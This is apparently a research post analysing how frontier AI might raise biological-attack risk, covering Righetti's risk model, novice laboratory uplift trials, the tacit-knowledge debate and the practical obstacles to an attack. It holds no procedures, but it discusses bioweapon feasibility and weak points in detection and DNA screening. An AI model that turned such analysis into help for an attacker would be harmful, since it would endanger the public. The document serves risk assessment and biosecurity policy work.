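Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in an essay in January 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, he fears that AI will raise the "disturbed loner" to the level of a virologist with a PhD. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says he would bet against attacks following at once, but worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people and a few years.

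Righetti's model conflicts with part of this picture. Righetti assumes that biologists are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they are more aware of the possibility and partly because they are more likely to succeed. If they were only as likely as STEM graduates to attempt one, the yearly chance of an attack without AI would be a third as high, and AI's help in the laboratory would multiply that chance by about nine instead of about four. So the less overlap there is today between people able to carry out an attack and people willing to, the larger the relative increase in risk if AI gives willing people the ability.

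The historical record gives some support to the view that having the skill to attack and wanting to are separate. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, more people have advanced expertise in biology than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. This suggests that gaining the skill rarely makes people want to attack, but we can't infer how rarely, because attacks would be rare even at the rate Righetti assumes. At that rate, all the world's biologists would be expected to carry out only about 0.15 virus attacks in 25 years.

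### How much of the sevenfold rise comes from more attempts?

When AI reaches the threshold in Righetti's model, laboratory success becomes more likely and the two less-trained groups make more attempts. Changing one at a time shows the effect of each. The results below are calculated from Righetti's single values, so they differ slightly from the simulated medians of 0.15% and 1.05%.

Without further help from AI, the chance of an epidemic is 0.16% a year. A higher rate of laboratory success alone raises it to 0.69%. Doubling the number of attempts by the two less-trained groups then raises it to 1.14%. Nearly half of the total increase comes from this assumed doubling.

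"Nearly half" depends on the order of the steps, however. If attempts doubled but AI gave no help in the laboratory, the chance would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, because nearly all the extra attempts would fail. It is more accurate to split the increase like this:

- 54% comes from better odds alone;
- 4% comes from extra attempts alone;
- 42% appears only if both happen.

Righetti's simulations give similar results. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises, to 10%. They stay below 33,000 if only the graduates' attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rates rise to these levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

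An uplift trial accounts for even less of the increase. The rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success alone takes the chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions about the other two groups and about attempts.

Doubling is only one possible response to better odds. The table keeps AI's help in the laboratory and varies the attempts.

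| Change in attempts | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| The two less-trained groups stop trying | 0.24% |
| Their attempts halve | 0.46% |
| Nobody's attempts change | 0.69% |
| Their attempts double, as Righetti assumes | 1.14% |
| Each group's attempts rise as much as its laboratory success | 5.3% |

Every row is above the 0.16% without AI. The top row is higher because biologists also succeed twice as often. A novice trigger can therefore mark an increase in risk even if AI brings in no new attackers, but the increase is much larger if better odds of success lead many more people to try.

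### Would better odds bring in more attackers?

Someone who expects a year's work for a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months' work for a 20% chance. Righetti uses this comparison to explain why groups with more expertise might try more often, and suggests that later risk models should directly link the rate of attempts to the rate of success. The same reasoning applies to a novice with a capable AI model.

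AI could also make more people think of biological weapons as an option, or encourage a user who would otherwise lose motivation. Righetti mentions both possible effects but quantifies neither. AI might also add attackers by making secrecy easier. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that AI can adapt its guidance as a human adviser would while letting an attacker work alone. This might draw in people who would never risk approaching an accomplice.

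AI can affect people's motives without providing any uplift. Olvera suggests that large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest in biological weapons. If AI caused such a shift, attempts could rise even if no model could help with a weapon, and tests of dangerous capabilities would not detect this risk.

More attempts would probably mean more careless attackers. Studies that Righetti cites found that 21% to 26% of lone attackers told someone about their specific plans, and one study found some kind of leak in 76% of cases. Righetti's values imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI's help and 5.2 with it, nearly all by people without a biology doctorate. If a quarter of those people talked, the authorities would get roughly one extra chance every 18 months to hear of a plot. Arrests might then deter others or lead to tighter controls. Righetti's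 operational success rate allows for arrests, but it doesn't fall as attempts become more common.

AI might also reduce leaks by replacing accomplices. One study cited by Righetti found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. It is unclear how much of that time the lone attackers spent doing anything illegal, so the figures may exaggerate how well they hid.

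Sources disagree about whether attackers respond to their odds of success at all. Axios quotes Amodei as saying that most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably and irrationally. Olvera writes that people who want to cause harm still weigh drawbacks against benefits. Both views make Righetti's doubling harder to support. If attackers ignore the odds, better odds won't bring in more of them, and if they weigh the odds carefully, most will prefer a bomb or a gun. The doubling requires people who respond to the odds and also have a reason to prefer disease, most clearly those who want to kill far more people than a bomb could.

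### Switching from bombs and guns

Olvera notes that an attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and that vaccinating allies beforehand would be hard to hide. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker to prepare and more predictable. AI also makes these attacks easier to plan, so it may not make disease more attractive by comparison.

This argument is strong for some attackers and weak for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 60% chance of success with a bomb and a 1% chance with a virus, and that AI raises these to 70% and 11%. An attacker who values both outcomes equally will choose the bomb with or without AI. An attacker who values an epidemic ten times as much will choose the bomb without AI, because 10 × 1% is less than 60%, but will switch to the virus with AI, because 10 × 11% is more than 70%. Righetti makes the related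 point that a terrorist who wants more than 100 deaths has other options, such as explosives or hijackings, but one who wants about 300,000 plausibly needs a weapon of mass destruction.

Difficulty can affect which weapon a group chooses. According to Righetti, the cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax before it gave up and made sarin, a nerve gas. With better advice, it might have stayed with biology, which would have meant more biological attempts without any more terrorists.

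Mexican drug cartels are a more recent example of attackers adopting a weapon as it becomes practical. Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. But a cartel can use a drone repeatedly, against a chosen rival, for profit. An epidemic offers none of those advantages, so the cartels' use of drones is only weak evidence that terrorists would take up viruses.

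Switching from conventional attacks could matter because they are much more common. Righetti cites databases with about 24,500 terrorist attacks in Europe and the United States, and 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If 1% of the conventional attackers had tried for such a weapon instead, there would have been about 245 more attempts, an increase of around 40%. Most of the conventional attackers might have been poor candidates for switching, though. Only a quarter of the European attacks and 11% of the American ones killed anyone, which suggests that many of the attackers were incompetent or weren't trying to kill.

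### What happens in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to estimate the two effects separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the research group SaferAI's paper on risk modelling, presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model uses the four factors from the risk-modelling paper: attackers, attempts, success and damage. The researchers first estimated these factors for attacks made with little or no AI, then asked how they would change as AI scored higher on two tests of hacking ability.

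In seven of the nine models, the best AI available at the time increased the total risk. AI brought in more attackers, let them try more often, improved their odds of success and increased the damage. The relative importance of these four factors varied with the kind of attack, and none was the main one across the models. If the same were true of biological weapons, an estimate based only on laboratory success would leave out much of the danger.

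These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the risk models, and the researchers had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. The language models' probability estimates were similar to the humans', but their estimates of the increases in the other factors were often much smaller.

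There are also good reasons to expect biological attacks to differ from cyberattacks. Many cybercriminals want money, so a cheaper or more reliable attack is more profitable and attracts more of them. They can repeat an attack on thousands of targets, and software can do much of the work. A biological attacker has no comparable profit and would need months of physical work for each attempt. There is also less data on biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there is a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

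### Separate ratings for terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues apply a similar split to catastrophic terrorism. In an August 2026 study, they examine how wars that aren't between great powers, including civil and proxy wars, affect the danger as AI improves. They define expected harm as attempt rate × success rate × severity and rate how likely each factor is to rise along three pathways.

| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
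|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from conflict zones | Unlikely to rise | Likely to rise soon, highly likely as AI advances | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps plan attacks | Likely to rise | Likely to rise | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

The ratings show confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so a "highly likely" increase could be as small as 1%. The ratings are also conditional on the groups getting access to sufficiently capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues have moderate confidence in the skills and planning pathways and the least in the coordination pathway, which has no historical precedent.

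The higher attempt rate in the planning row is little evidence for the doubling of attempts that Righetti assumes. Kempkey and colleagues count a larger pool of capable people as a higher attempt rate, whereas Righetti counts it under laboratory and operational success. Their rating could therefore be right even if nobody became more willing to attack. Anyone who combined their higher attempt rate with Righetti's larger capable pool would risk counting the same effect twice.

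### Which data could separate the effects?

Each effect would leave a different pattern in a complete record of plots, including those that people abandoned.

| What AI does | Biological attempts | Share of attempts that succeed | Plots with other weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the odds only | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| Brings in new attackers only | Rise | Unchanged, or falls if they are less able | Unchanged |
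| Draws attackers from other weapons | Rise | Depends on their skill | Fall |

In practice, several of these could happen at once. With Righetti's values, AI's help in the laboratory raises the share of attempts that end in an attack from 0.3% to 1.3%. If the less-trained groups then make twice as many attempts, the share falls to 1.1%, because most of the added attempts come from people with a lower chance of success. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the danger had fallen slightly, although the extra attempts had increased it.

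Trials can measure the odds that an attempt succeeds, especially if they record how long participants persist and whether AI helps those who would otherwise have given up. Attempts are harder to count. Developers could track the share of users who seriously seek help with biological weapons and check whether it rises when a more capable model appears. If requests about bombs fall at the same time, that would suggest attackers are switching weapons. Developers might also be able to tell from conversation records whether a person arrived with a plan or formed one while using the model. But many such requests would come from curious people or from researchers testing the safeguards, and better detection could be mistaken for a rise in attempts.

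Police and intelligence records would be more relevant evidence, but they may contain too few cases to show a change. Righetti's attempt rates are consistent with the two known cases involving graduates if one attempt in nine becomes known. If those rates and that share are right, we would expect about three known attempts in ten years without AI's help, and about six if AI doubled the attempts of the less-trained groups. Even after a doubling, there would be a one-in-six chance of seeing three or fewer.

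More common crimes could show sooner whether AI adds attackers. If specialists are right that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use ricin, agencies that see most of those cases could notice a doubling within a year or two. They could then investigate whether the extra people turned to ricin because of AI or only used AI while pursuing it. However, the findings would be less informative about people who want to start an epidemic.

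## Is missing knowledge what stops would-be attackers?

An AI model can advise a would-be attacker, but it can't supply materials or practise a technique for them. How much the advice helps depends on why people fail without it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 990 of every 1,000 novices fail to make a harmful agent. If all 990 lack both good instructions and manual skill, a model that provides only good instructions won't enable any of them to succeed. If half of them lack only the instructions, the same model will enable 495 more to succeed. The developers' thresholds for helping novices therefore rest on the assumption that many people lack little except what a model can tell them.

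Anthropic used this reasoning when it narrowed its focus to chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote to its February risk report, it said it was setting aside radiological and nuclear weapons for now because they are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". A physicist with perfect plans for a nuclear bomb, for example, still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Anthropic argued that knowledge could speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more.

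Anthropic also wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it "would be less worried" about AI helping novices if laboratory work depended so heavily on unwritten skill that they all failed. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed experts' disagreement on this point among the reasons it couldn't tell how much risk its models posed.

### What written instructions leave out

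Laboratory know-how comes in several forms, and a chatbot can supply some of them more easily than others:

- **Written information** is anything a person can look up, such as a published method. A model can find it, combine it and explain it.
- **Troubleshooting** means working out why an attempt failed. A model can help if the user describes or photographs the problem well enough.
- **Hand skill** comes from practice, as in learning to ride a bicycle. A model can coach, but the person still has to practise.
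- **Unwritten judgement** is what experienced people know but have never put on paper, such as which parts of a method matter most.

Manual skill and unwritten judgement are both tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add a communal kind, which exists only in the coordinated work of a team. They also point out that experts could write down much of their judgement if they tried. A model may have learned what experts have already written down.

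### Why sceptics expect little from AI

Some sceptics think the information is already available. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models provided nothing beyond what was on the internet. Others think information was never the main obstacle. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, make both arguments but put more weight on the second. They describe information as an early step in a process that runs from a harmful intention, through making and testing a biological agent, to releasing it. The later steps require specialist training, equipment and materials.

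They found no study connecting better information from AI to success at any later step. The studies that compared AI with the internet had found no clear advantage even in planning. But these studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which developers have long since replaced. A model that gives much better answers than a search engine would undermine the claim that the information is already available, but it wouldn't show that information is enough to carry out an attack.

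The belief that information isn't enough comes from older research on weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such programmes depend on teams whose members learn from one another over years, and that bad management can waste the work of good scientists. One of her examples is the Soviet programme, which had to send experienced staff to a new plant to produce an anthrax weapon there because written procedures weren't enough. Kathleen Vogel studied the first construction of a virus from synthetic DNA and found that it depended on skills the laboratory had built up over many years. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson accept that communications technology has eroded part of this barrier, but argue that overlooking tacit knowledge gives a distorted picture of the threat.

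The Soviet example is more informative about large programmes than about novices, because a factory that must make a uniform product in bulk needs many people to coordinate their work and a lone actor does not.

Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the groups that the triggers describe. It had money, time and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks killed nobody. Its lead biologist misunderstood one agent and couldn't make a written procedure work. The anthrax that the cult released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Only the trouble with the written procedure clearly points to missing tacit knowledge. The other failures look more like factual errors that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. Aum is therefore good evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, but weaker evidence that advice wouldn't have helped.

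### Are the necessary skills common?

Other experts regard the skills as real but ordinary. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that a person with relatively common laboratory skills and basic equipment could make some known viruses. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in 2025 that safety assessments of AI overrate tacit knowledge. People can also now buy standard kits for laboratory steps that once took skill and preparation.

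Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each type of skill:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
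| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that critics treat all five as a single barrier, which makes the basic skills look as hard to acquire as expert judgement. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but believe the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it.

The outcome of the debate depends largely on this last claim, and their public evidence for it is indirect. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms. But nearly all of these people had teachers, and many biology graduates have done little demanding laboratory work. SecureBio's scientists also estimated the learning times rather than measuring them. Finding out what novices can do without a teacher requires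 observing them in a laboratory.

### The first laboratory trials were small

Anthropic ran such a trial in 2024, in which eight people attempted some basic procedures. Some participants had a version of Claude, and the others had only the internet. Claude brought no visible benefit, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. This applies only to simple techniques, and the trial couldn't show what AI adds to a task that most people can already do.

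Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave a common three-day procedure to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's 2024 model o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

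A second attempt brought the number of successes with o1 to four. The paper reports three successes without o1, but its counts, one from each attempt, add up to two. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the trial doesn't show how novices do alone. In an early version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could handle sound and video kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

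The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested harder laboratory work but published little about it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no number of participants and no results for a comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded without the model. Heavier use may not explain the success either, because determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. AISI does report that AI helped non-experts write procedures much better than the internet did, but that tests written information, not hand skill.

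### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest trial in the summer of 2025. By then, models did extremely well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The trial tested whether this ability would help a novice in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

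Each participant could spend up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial therefore tested written information, troubleshooting and hand skill together. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. (Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.)

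The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people without AI finished them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

So few people finished that the comparison is imprecise. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It still provides evidence against a very large effect, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points fewer finishers with AI to 7 points more. Under Righetti's test, a gain of 10 points is worrying, so these models probably fell short of that level, at least for people working for eight weeks.

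Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, the three core ones and two simpler exercises. They estimated that a person with AI was about 1.3 times as likely to finish the core tasks as a person without it, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.4. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If AI made the STEM graduates in Righetti's model 1.3 times as likely to succeed, and changed nothing else, the chance of an epidemic would rise only from 0.16% to 0.17% a year. If it made them 2.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance would reach 0.20%.

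The results for individual tasks don't fit the sceptics' view neatly, because the task that seemed to need the most tacit knowledge was among the easier ones in this trial. That task was growing cells, which requires clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Without AI, 55% of people managed it, far more than the organisers had expected. With AI, 69% managed it, and the group succeeded about six days sooner. (If AI made no difference, a gap in success this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.) Assembling DNA depends more on information, because the main difficulty is choosing the right components, and only 16% of people with AI completed it.

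Manual skill still mattered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show movements that text only describes. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to rate it as less helpful, while those without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Some participants may not have known how to get the most from the models, since four in ten never uploaded a photograph. But those who used AI more weren't clearly better at growing cells, unlike the heavier users in AISI's studies.

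### Better steps without more finishers

People with AI got further in the trial than those without it, even though no more of them finished. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with AI completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as some assurance that AI had no large effect, with signs that it helped modestly with individual tasks.

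These findings are compatible because a person must complete every core task to count as a success. Suppose there are three independent tasks, which 60%, 35% and 30% of people complete without AI (these figures are invented). Then 6.3% of people complete all three (0.60 × 0.35 × 0.30). If AI raises each rate by a tenth, to 66%, 38.5% and 33%, that share rises to 8.4%. In two groups of 76 people, we would expect about five people to complete all three tasks without AI and six with it. Counts this small vary so much that the group with AI would have *fewer* successes about a quarter of the time by chance.

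Faster progress also does not increase the number of people who finish if most people then fail at the same later step. The group with AI did worse at only one tracked step, completing the DNA task. Helping people reach such an obstacle sooner makes little difference unless something removes it, in which case everyone stuck there can move on. The eight-week limit also hides progress, because a person who was nearly finished in August counted as a failure, while an attacker could have continued into September.

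### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Some people took the trial as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, while others thought the models weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to settle this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The work was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND.

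They concentrated on the DNA task, in which people had to choose components and a method before doing any work by hand. In the group with AI, 60 of the 77 participants ordered materials, and the original analysis recorded that 56 of them ordered the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most people had failed because of poor technique. But many had ordered several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people were using the wrong components and another four were using the wrong method. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

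This suggests that much of the failure came from the advice participants received rather than their hand skills, since the models often recommended the wrong components. Hand skill was still a problem, because 17 people failed even with the right components and method. The 41% figure may also be too high for the group as a whole, if those who chose correctly were also more careful workers.

If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If results on the other core tasks had stayed the same and success in one task didn't depend on success in another, the share finishing all three would have roughly doubled, from 5% to 11%. That is about four percentage points above the group without AI, so correcting this one weakness wouldn't have produced a ten-point gain even on these generous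 assumptions.

### The models have moved on

Developers have since replaced every model in these trials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. Active Site's result is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but no reason for reassurance about those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But a newer model's correct answers to questions from the transcripts don't show that it would help someone in a laboratory.

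No finished laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to be public. A July comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes laboratory trials run by Anthropic, Los Alamos and Active Site, with 8, 10 and 153 participants. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection, the company's own laboratory trials were at an early stage in November.

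GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that rigorous long studies are too slow for developers' release schedules, and recommends running one every six months. It adds that nobody knows yet whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside them. A paid volunteer with a well-stocked laboratory has advantages that an attacker may lack, but the attacker may have more motivation and time.

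Better models could also make hand skill less important by directing machines. Chan and colleagues describe a system that combines AI models with a two-armed robot and grows cells about as well as people do by hand. They still conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. A novice without access to such a robot would have to do the work by hand.

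Until new trials appear, forecasts offer a rough guide. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict Active Site's results before they were known.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
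| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The 17 virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, although the sample is small. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters didn't have Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence that bad advice had held people back.

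The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. So a fivefold increase in novices' success rate with AI would only about double the estimated risk. We would expect this if laboratory skill is an important obstacle for novices but other people would cause many of the outbreaks, or if other obstacles would stop many of the novices who gained the skill.

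### How often would novices succeed without AI?

The tacit-knowledge debate is partly a disagreement about how often novices succeed in the laboratory without AI. The experts in the assessment by Rose and colleagues put the rate between 0 and 5%, and Righetti puts it at 1% for STEM graduates.

Some specialists' views imply much lower rates. Olvera quotes one who thought that only 40 to 70 people at American universities were capable. Righetti's factor of 3.5 for scaling from America to the world would make that 140 to 245 people. Even if all of them were among Righetti's 150,000 biologists, they would be less than 0.2% of that group, whereas Righetti assumes that 20% could succeed. A typical novice's chance would presumably be lower still. The comparison is rough because the specialist's estimate covers only people at universities and may leave out those who could acquire the skill during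 the attempt, whom Righetti includes.

Active Site's 6.6% looks high beside all but the most pessimistic of these estimates, but both it and Righetti's 1% could be right, because Active Site tested something easier. Its participants had a laboratory and materials, half were studying biology or a related subject, and they performed simplified tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. Righetti's 1% is for making a virus about as complex as influenza, and includes people who give up after a month.

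The table shows how much this disagreement affects Righetti's results. The rows differ only in the success rate of STEM graduates without AI. The last column adds the ten percentage points that define Righetti's threshold, together with the other changes Righetti assumes at that point.

| STEM graduates' success without AI | Chance of an epidemic per year, without AI | With AI at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
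| 0.1% | 0.13% | 1.08% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| 5% | 0.29% | 1.39% |

A fiftyfold disagreement about how often novices succeed without AI changes the estimated risk at the threshold by less than a third, because nearly all of their success there comes from the ten percentage points that AI adds. The disagreement matters more to a developer that measures uplift as a ratio, because the number of successes a given ratio adds depends on the starting rate.

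The starting rate may also indicate how hard the threshold is to reach. If only one graduate in a thousand succeeds with full internet access, and most of the others fail because they lack manual skill or persistence, better answers alone are unlikely to add ten percentage points. If the others fail mainly because they can't tell good instructions from bad, as many of Active Site's participants apparently couldn't, a more accurate model might add ten points quickly.

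## Which material and practical obstacles are assumed to remain?

The volunteers in Active Site's trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a list. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and then release the agent.

After interviewing experts, Righetti described four material and practical obstacles. The hardest, rated medium difficulty, is getting hazardous material, especially made-to-order DNA, which many suppliers check before shipping. Setting up a working laboratory is rated low because few laws restrict the equipment, though keeping the lab sterile takes care, and poor sterility may explain one of Aum Shinrikyo's failures. Avoiding the police and releasing the agent are both rated low to medium, though the experts disagreed strongly about release.

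The evidence on detection is mostly anecdotal. American officials found an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, because it broke building regulations; until then, nobody had known what it was. One chance discovery doesn't show how many others go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls US biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. AI could also weaken an informal safeguard, because a would-be attacker could ask a model instead of a professional who might alert the authorities.

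Many of Righetti's interviewees thought these obstacles much easier to overcome than the laboratory work. They also stressed that many lone attackers are incompetent and make practical mistakes.

### Multiplying the stages

Anterola and colleagues turn a list like this into a formula. They divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading controls. The chance of success is the product of six probabilities:

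**P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆**

Each probability is for people who have already passed every earlier stage. Planning depends mainly on information, while the later stages depend more on physical access, practical skill or getting past institutions such as DNA suppliers. Anterola and colleagues give no values for biological attacks, so the figures in the example below are invented. The example also has only four stages.

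| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Laboratory work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Materials | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of success** | **0.05%** | **0.225%** |

AI makes success 4.5 times as likely, but the attacker still fails more than 99% of the time. If the chance of passing the materials stage were 50% instead of 1%, the same help would raise the overall chance of success from 2.5% to 11.25%. The ratio would still be 4.5, but AI would add fifty times as many successes per attempt.

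Sceptics rely on this kind of reasoning. Peppin and colleagues conclude that language models without specialised biological abilities are unlikely to present a risk if they can't affect the other stages. That follows if one of those stages is nearly impassable. Righetti's figures don't include such a stage. In them, novices have a 26% chance of passing all the practical obstacles, so their chance of passing any single one must be at least 26%.

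### When the product comes out too low

Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery as stages with several possible routes, so each stage is no harder than its easiest route. Suppose one way of getting a material works 40% of the time and another works 30% of the time, and a new law cuts the first to 1%. An attacker who can try only one route switches to the second, so the chance of passing the stage falls by only a quarter, from 40% to 30%, even though the first route is now forty times less likely to work.

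The other complication is that people who pass one hard stage are more likely to pass the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 in every 100 would-be attackers are very able and pass each of two hard stages 80% of the time, while the other 90 pass each stage 2% of the time. If everyone attempted both stages, 9.8% would pass each one, so treating the stages as independent suggests that about 1% would pass both. The true figure is 6.4%, because most people who pass the first stage are very able.

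AI can reverse this error. In the example, 66% of the people who pass the first stage without AI also pass the second. If AI gave everyone an 80% chance of passing the first stage but no help with the second, 80 people in every hundred would pass the first stage, and applying the 66% rate would give 53 successes. Fewer than eight would actually succeed, because nearly all the people who passed the first stage because of AI would fail the second. The success rate of people who passed without AI therefore can't simply be applied to those who passed because of it. Righetti keeps the rate unchanged only by assuming that AI also helps with the practical obstacles.

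Anterola and colleagues allow for this link by using conditional probabilities, but accept that experts may not manage to estimate them well.

### How often do people overcome the practical obstacles?

Righetti's operational success rate is also conditional on already being able to make a virus in a good laboratory. Reviewers of an early draft had pointed out that people who could do this would be unusually capable or determined. If laboratory success were mostly luck, the rate would not need adjusting for this.

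Nobody has data on such people, so Righetti compares several reference classes:

| Reference class | Success rate | Righetti's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Four difficult tasks, each with a 30% chance of failure | 24% | Estimate |
| Lone actors who sought a biological weapon | 21% (10 of 48) | Estimate |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons, 20th century | 57% (8 of 14) | Too high |
| Lone attackers who kept their specific plans secret | 74–79% | Too high |
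| High-value heists | 78% (18 of 23) | Too high |
| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone, US and Europe | 11–25% | Too low |
| Plots that at least injured a US president | 6% (2 of 32) | Too low |
| Forecasts of whether a science graduate could get the DNA | 1–10% | Too low |

The second row looks the most relevant, and it is consistent with the 20% success rate for all plots involving biological agents in the same database. But the database defines success as obtaining a weapon, which can include making it, so multiplying that rate by a laboratory success rate would count some laboratory failures twice and make the estimate too low. Failed attempts missing from the database would make it too high.

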